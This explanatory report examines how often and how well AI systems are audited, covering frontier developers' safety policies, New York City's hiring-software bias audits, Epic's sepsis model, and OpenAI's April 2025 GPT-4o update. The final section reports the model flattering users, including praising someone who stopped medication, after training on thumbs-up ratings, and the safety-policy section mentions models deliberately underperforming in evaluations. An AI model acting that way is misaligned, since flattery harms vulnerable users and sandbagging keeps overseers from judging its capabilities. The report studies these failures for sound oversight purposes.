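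Signatories run relatively light evaluations at points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute, or when more users gain access. They also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. Depending on what they find, they widen or deepen the assessment. They must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Even without such grounds, they must repeat the full assessment for their most capable models and send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

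The "materially undermined" rule is useful after a missed failure. If a model passed an assessment and later turned out to have had a dangerous capability all along, the developer would have to reopen the assessment, even if the model had not changed. But the developer decides whether the grounds are reasonable, and it may be reluctant to conclude that its own assessment was wrong.

The Code does not specify who should audit these assessments. Signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories may use their own staff or outsiders.

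The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, though these do not apply yet. Under Article 15, such systems must perform consistently and be appropriately accurate and robust. A developer that breaches its obligations could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers must also monitor their systems after release. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that rules like these set expectations for a system without specifying how to audit it.

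### What developers have committed to

Developers' own safety policies mainly cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A chatbot that began to give wrong medication doses would probably not trigger any of the evaluations described here.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in training methods. Version 2.2, which METR quotes, kept the fourfold increase but allowed six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning to build up before a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of those improvements. A designated officer could also order an assessment at any time.

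A longer interval between audits does not necessarily delay the detection of failures. By the delay formula, a three-month interval with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a six-month interval with a sensitivity of 0.8 both give an expected delay of four and a half months. If evaluators used the extra time to make each audit more sensitive, the change could have left the expected delay unchanged, but they would need to measure the sensitivity to know.

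Anthropic also chose a sensible baseline, the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If four updates in a row each increase effective compute by half, none comes near a fourfold increase, but together they amount to a fivefold one, so the fourth would trigger an assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy, version 2.2, with version 3.0, a complete rewrite organized around risk reports and safety roadmaps.

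Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied on triggers. It applied to every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, to significant changes in how people could use an existing model, and to small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. However, OpenAI has to test for an unexpected gain to discover it. In May 2026, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes as an attempt to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

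In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind committed to a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model, and to another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. DeepMind looks for such changes partly with automated benchmarks, so if the benchmarks miss a new capability, the deeper assessment may never take place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a further provision that DeepMind may update its safety arguments and safeguards if monitoring after release shows a need.

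Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver set fixed intervals as well as triggers. The table compares these policies with the two sets of legal rules. "None described" means that METR, Stelling and colleagues or the law firms mention no such provision.

| Rule | Interval | Trigger | Who audits or evaluates | After a failed audit | After a mistaken pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | One year | None described | Independent third party | Attorney general enforces the law | None described |
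| EU Code of Practice | Six months for a developer's most capable models | Preset points in development and use; serious incidents; loss of confidence in an earlier justification | Developer | Developer must make the risk acceptable before proceeding | New full assessment and updated report |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Six months | Fourfold effective compute; officer's decision | Anthropic, with an outside review of procedures about once a year | Temporary safeguards or, failing that, withdrawal of the model | None described |
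| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | None described | New frontier model, significant change in use, unexpected gain in capability | OpenAI, with outside testers if it considers them necessary | More safeguards or different release conditions | None described |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None described | New capability or material gain in performance | Google DeepMind | Safeguards to bring the risk to an acceptable level | May update safety arguments and safeguards |
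| Microsoft | Six months | Stages of training; planned release | Microsoft | Pause until it can reduce the risk | None described |
| Naver | Three months | Sixfold gain in performance | Naver | No release without effective safeguards | None described |

The last column is mostly empty. Few developers have planned what to do if they learn that an earlier evaluation missed a danger, although they have planned for evaluations that find one.

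### How an independent rating scored the intervals

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the developer committed to a regular evaluation schedule. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy at the time specified both a fixed period and an amount of compute. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

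A framework that scores well for frequency can still score poorly in other areas. Naver scored 8% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring as a whole. Anthropic's overall score was the highest of the twelve, at only 34%. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they assessed written commitments, which developers may not keep, and that they looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality.

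In the same rating, nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for monitoring their released models for new kinds of risk, which suggests that these schedules would not cover many failures.

### Whether the rules test the audit itself

Several of the rules address sensitivity indirectly through elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack abilities that it has, and an attacker may later find a way around the refusals. Evaluators therefore often test a version that refuses less, give the model useful tools, or train it further on the task.

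Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to test models without the safety training that could hide a capability. OpenAI committed to similar measures and described any single attempt at elicitation as a lower limit on what the model can do. It also said it invests in evaluations with "high recall", meaning high sensitivity. These are good practices, but in the passages that METR and Stelling and colleagues quote, neither company committed to a minimum sensitivity or to a trial on a known positive.

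The EU's Code goes further than most by requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques in a full assessment to minimize the risk that a model's abilities go undetected, including because the model deliberately performs badly during the test. The lighter evaluations between full assessments do not have to meet this standard. The most frequent checks may therefore have the least certain sensitivity, although their results help decide whether a developer carries out a deeper assessment.

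The law firms describe who must carry out the Illinois audit, how often, and who receives the results. They mention no requirement to show that the audit could detect a violation.

Stelling and colleagues scored developers on how well they justified their elicitation methods, which is the closest the rating comes to scoring sensitivity. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five of the twelve developers scored zero. Outsiders would have trouble checking these justifications. No developer scored above 25% for letting third parties review or help design its evaluation methods, and all twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

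## New York City's annual bias audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software on July 5, 2023. Outsiders have since been able to test how well the law's audits work because employers must publish the results.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that produce a score, ranking or similar output with a large influence on the decision. The influence is large enough if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Résumé-screening software used to select who gets an interview can therefore fall under the law even if a person makes the final choice.

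An employer may use hiring software covered by New York City's law only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the software, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the figures for each group. It must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

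The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the department's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of its selection rate.

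US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### What the calculation cannot detect

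The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or every applicant with a disability, and still have good ratios. Federal law prohibits both kinds of discrimination (Legal 500, *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI*, 2026). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the first legal settlement over biased hiring algorithms, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out all older applicants.

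Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. They account for 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The exception is statistically reasonable because ratios for such small groups are unstable. The tool selected seven of these women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.8, the auditor would need data on about 180 women from this group, which would take over ten years to collect at 17 a year. The summary must still give an omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader could combine the figures from several audits.

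The rule allows pooling data from several employers, which produces larger groups but can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, while the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women. The tenth employer's impact ratio for women is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying analyses.

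Measuring scores against the median can also miss a disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But an employer might interview only the top 20 applicants, and if 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

None of these ratios depend on who is qualified for the job. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that a bias audit has to consider whether the scores are valid. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would reject many of the best candidates. A tool could also pick the ablest men but choose an equal number of women at random. This would be unfair to the ablest women but wouldn't affect the ratio.

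Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it. The department's example leaves 250 people out of the calculation for this reason. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

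An employer without enough data from real use may substitute test data, for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the audit reports in the collection relied on test data, and some of these audits used scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result, so almost any tool would pass such an audit.

Finally, the vendor may change the model after the audit. The rule's section on bias audits sets the one-year limit but doesn't require an earlier audit after an update. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they had trouble telling whether a difference between the two years came from a change in the tool. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, so they couldn't be used to detect later changes.

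More frequent audits would help catch a changed model if each used new data. They would not help with age, disability, qualifications or pooling, and they would worsen the problem of small groups if each covered only the applicants since the last audit.

### How many employers published an audit

The law also provides little information about a tool if the employer using it never publishes an audit. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had audit reports and 12 had notices.

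The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software has too little influence on decisions to count. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check such claims, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

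The study's sample consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell University students, and the student investigators could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The study covers only the law's first months, and compliance may have changed since.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may have kept them private. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though they could not find out why. In the later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because it counts audits rather than individual ratios.

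### The state's second look at the same companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

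*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also reports 17 potential violations, several of which may come from one company. It describes problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits.

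The two reviews differed in method. The city has a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and an Office of Technology and Innovation that can give expert advice. The Comptroller found that the department had used neither when it decided whether the companies had potentially broken the law.

Both reviews covered the same 32 companies, so the difference in their results has to come from the reviews rather than the companies. The Comptroller's review can therefore be used to estimate the sensitivity of the city's review, meaning the share of real violations it found. If all 17 potential violations are real and include the one that the city found, that sensitivity was about 6%. If only six are real, including that one, it was about 17%. Any violations that both reviews missed would lower these figures, and the overlap between two audits can be used to estimate how many were missed.

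The delay formula implies that an annual review with a sensitivity of 6% would take more than sixteen years on average to find a violation. That estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that misses are random, and reviewers who leave out the workbook and the technical experts every year will tend to miss the same things. A second review by colleagues using the same shortcuts might have agreed with the first, so second reviews need an independent method as well as different staff.

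The Comptroller may have counted too many violations, but Gerchick and colleagues give some reason to believe that one was too few. Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, and the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits they collected. Some employers may have posted it elsewhere, but a reviewer with a checklist would at least have asked about it.

Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit. The city relied mainly on complaints to find companies that hadn't. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt. The small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

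### What the city agreed to change

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff and track each complaint until it is closed. It also promised to consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

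The department declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the Comptroller found. It may still look into some of the 17. The last refusal is particularly unfortunate because a full investigation would show how many were real. The department could also use confirmed violations as known positives to test its new review procedure.

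Since then the department has gained staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 new positions on top of about 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. In the fall of 2026 it announced a policy statement warning against harmful uses of algorithms. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) attributes the statement to three city agencies. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The new division could review bias audits much better, but its work also covers pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay.

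### The case for a minimum standard

Defenders of Local Law 144 can fairly say it was never meant to detect every kind of bias. The department's FAQ describes the law's requirements as a minimum, and auditors may add to them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also describe a minimum set of tests and hope other cities and states can learn from its limits. Their firm sells software for these audits, so it has an interest in the law's survival.

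Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think the law may do good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The publication requirement has also helped by making the audits easier for the researchers and the Comptroller to examine.

A minimum standard can do harm if people mistake it for a full one. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", although the public version of the audit did not even give the number of applicants in each group. They recommend that future laws require version numbers, a central public collection of audits, and that old reports be preserved. These changes would be inexpensive and would make re-examination much easier.

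Stricter calculations could improve the audits but lead fewer employers to publish them, unless the city also looks for employers that publish none. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and Wright and colleagues suspect that some employers consider it safer to publish nothing. The legal risk of publishing may have grown in December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to expressly allow claims based on discriminatory effects without intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

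## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Hospital records usually show which patients became ill, so medical prediction software is easier to audit than hiring software, where auditors never find out whether rejected applicants would have done the job well. But auditors of medical software still have to define the illness and decide how early a warning must come to count as correct. Those two choices determined whether a model sold by Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, scored well or no better than chance.

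### What the model predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable.

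Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, using a weighted sum of items in the patient's record, including antibiotics. Each hospital chooses the score at which clinicians receive an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

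Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents gave an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

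### The Michigan audit of 2021

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalization as involving sepsis if it met public-health surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code combined with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

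| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the others | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of six | Share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged | 33% |
| Share alerted on | Share of all hospitalized patients whom the model flagged | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% |

The absence of an alert gave clinicians almost no reassurance. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before they looked at the score and still 5.4% if there was no alert.

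Many of the correct alerts would also have been of little use. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Clinicians would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

### Why Epic's own figures looked better

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he objected that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes alone.

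Hospitals usually bill for sepsis only if a clinician has recognized it, so a test that relies on billing codes tends to leave out the cases that everyone missed. The cases that remain have plenty of evidence in the record that clinicians suspected sepsis. Billing codes also don't give the hour sepsis began, so they can't show whether a high score came early enough to help.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another study of the original model, which also used diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83. This fits Singh's explanation, but the patients also differed, so the codes may account for only part of the gap.

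The model's inputs probably added to the problem. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and those orders can raise the score. A test that includes scores from after the order credits the model with the doctor's suspicion. Kamran and colleagues call this "label leakage". It causes systematic misses, as does the use of billing codes.

### How the time window changes the result

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing mattered. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they took the highest score before a cutoff, because that score determines whether the patient triggers an alert. Then they moved the cutoff earlier and repeated the calculation.

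Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics at noon, the score passes six at 1 p.m., and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. The alert counts as a success if the evaluation includes scores up to 2 p.m. or discharge, but as a miss if it includes only scores up to noon, because the doctor had already acted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

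| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figures in the last row are no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so a clinician who picked patients at random would have been right about as often as the alerts.

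An earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less information, which makes prediction harder. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders. Between the second cutoff and the third, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the earlier timing probably explains much of the drop, and the Epic model's use of the doctors' actions some of the rest.

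The last cutoff may be too strict. Doctors can order a lactate test without being convinced that the patient has sepsis, so an alert after the test could speed up treatment. But when Kamran and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics or fluids as the cutoff, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

### What Epic changed and how the new version performed

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Results for the first version don't describe the model now used at hospitals that have switched. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. These are Epic's figures, published in Wong,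 Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

That study covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered version 2's AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic seems to have fixed most of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found. But false alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

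These figures call for caution because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model warns about none of them, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of all cases.

The hospitals were also already using the alerts. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 by counting an infection as suspected when a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

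Auditors can avoid the second problem by running the model silently, so that clinicians never see the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition of sepsis used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the public-health surveillance definition. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order.

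Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger effect from how auditors count alerts. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they counted each hospitalization once, by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

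Counting each hospitalization once ignores false alarms early in a patient's stay if the patient later develops sepsis. It also favors the model because most patients without sepsis leave within hours, before they can trigger many alerts. The figure of 0.62 is probably too low for hospitals that retrain the model, since these three hospitals had not done so. Dutta and colleagues made a similar calculation for their retrained model and got 0.84.

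A correct alert may come too late even if it precedes the patient meeting the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met that definition. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the typical warning came only 3.4 hours before the patient met it.

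None of these tests shows whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one study of a hospital where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts based on Epic's model. They consider it weak evidence, partly because greater attention to sepsis may have led clinicians to diagnose milder cases.

### Why hospitals need their own audits

Michigan's 2021 result for the original model was probably worse than many community hospitals would have found, so a hospital that was happy with the model could reasonably have replied that the result didn't apply to it. The original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan also had the lowest AUROC of the four health systems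 that tested version 2.

But a good result at one hospital, like a bad one, may not hold at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on local prevalence. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients, 27% of its alerts are correct at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 9% are correct where 2% do. Clinicians at the hospital with lower prevalence would have much more reason to start ignoring the alerts.

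Retraining makes it even harder to apply one hospital's results to another, because each hospital then has a slightly different model. A hospital should therefore repeat its audit after it retrains the model, changes the threshold, changes how quickly it takes blood counts, or gets a new version from Epic.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases to do this well. An auditor needs about 370 sepsis cases to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points. The two small rural hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. Each would need more than three years to collect 370, and a quarterly audit would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases, but as with New York's hiring audits, pooling could hide a failure at one of them.

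Auditing more often, as larger hospitals could, may not add much while the model and its setting stay the same. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's AUROC weekly from March to August 2024 and found no drift. Over the same period, switching between definitions of sepsis changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. In those months, an auditor would have learned more from trying a second definition than from repeating the same test every week.

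### What the FDA has proposed

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked which measures others use for deployed medical AI, how they detect changes in performance and what triggers a closer evaluation. The FDA acknowledged that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behavior in changing real-world conditions. The request proposed no rules. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025), an earlier draft guidance set out expectations for monitoring performance throughout a product's life.

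In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* explains that supporting time-critical decisions is no longer enough by itself to make software a device. But the training provider CITI Program reports that the guidance still lists time-critical alarms, such as sepsis alerts, among device functions. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington doesn't consider the revision a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

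An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 covers medical devices that, unlike Epic's sepsis models, use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on the market and rely more on monitoring afterward, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements, and comments are due by October 19, 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

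If the FDA comes to rely more on monitoring, it will have to specify outcome definitions and time windows. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that gives no early warning.

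## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI judged ChatGPT's replies partly by whether users liked them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well by that measure but turned out to flatter people. Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but OpenAI has no comparable record of whether ChatGPT's replies helped people.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

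The problem took only about three days to detect, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These reports don't show how common such replies were. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

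### How training made the model flatter people

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

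Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Users rate responses long before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who has just stopped taking their medication may be grateful for encouragement and then become ill weeks later. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What each stage of the review measured

OpenAI's review of the combined update before release was, in this report's terms, an audit triggered by an update. It was well timed because it took place before the fault could reach most users.

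The offline evaluations used prepared questions to test math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. But none of these evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users do harm, which leaves out users who simply want approval for a bad decision. OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health, which might have exposed some of the worst behavior, but it doesn't explain in its account why those tests didn't flag a problem. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches.

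In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the new model and judged whether it behaved as intended. Some felt that the model was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which some users got the new model and others kept the old one. The test compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely whether the replies had become more helpful or more flattering.

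A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report, published earlier that month, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. With more time, the testers might have worked out what was bothering them, but more time on the same automated tests would probably have achieved little.

### The decision to launch

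OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy about the update, but the results were good everywhere else. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision to release the update should have depended on whether the A/B test would have gone worse if the testers were right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%. If a sound update passes the A/B test 95% of the time and a faulty one only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 7%. But if the test can't detect the fault, both kinds of update pass equally often and the probability stays at 25%. With sycophancy, a good result might even raise the probability of a fault, since people often enjoy flattery.

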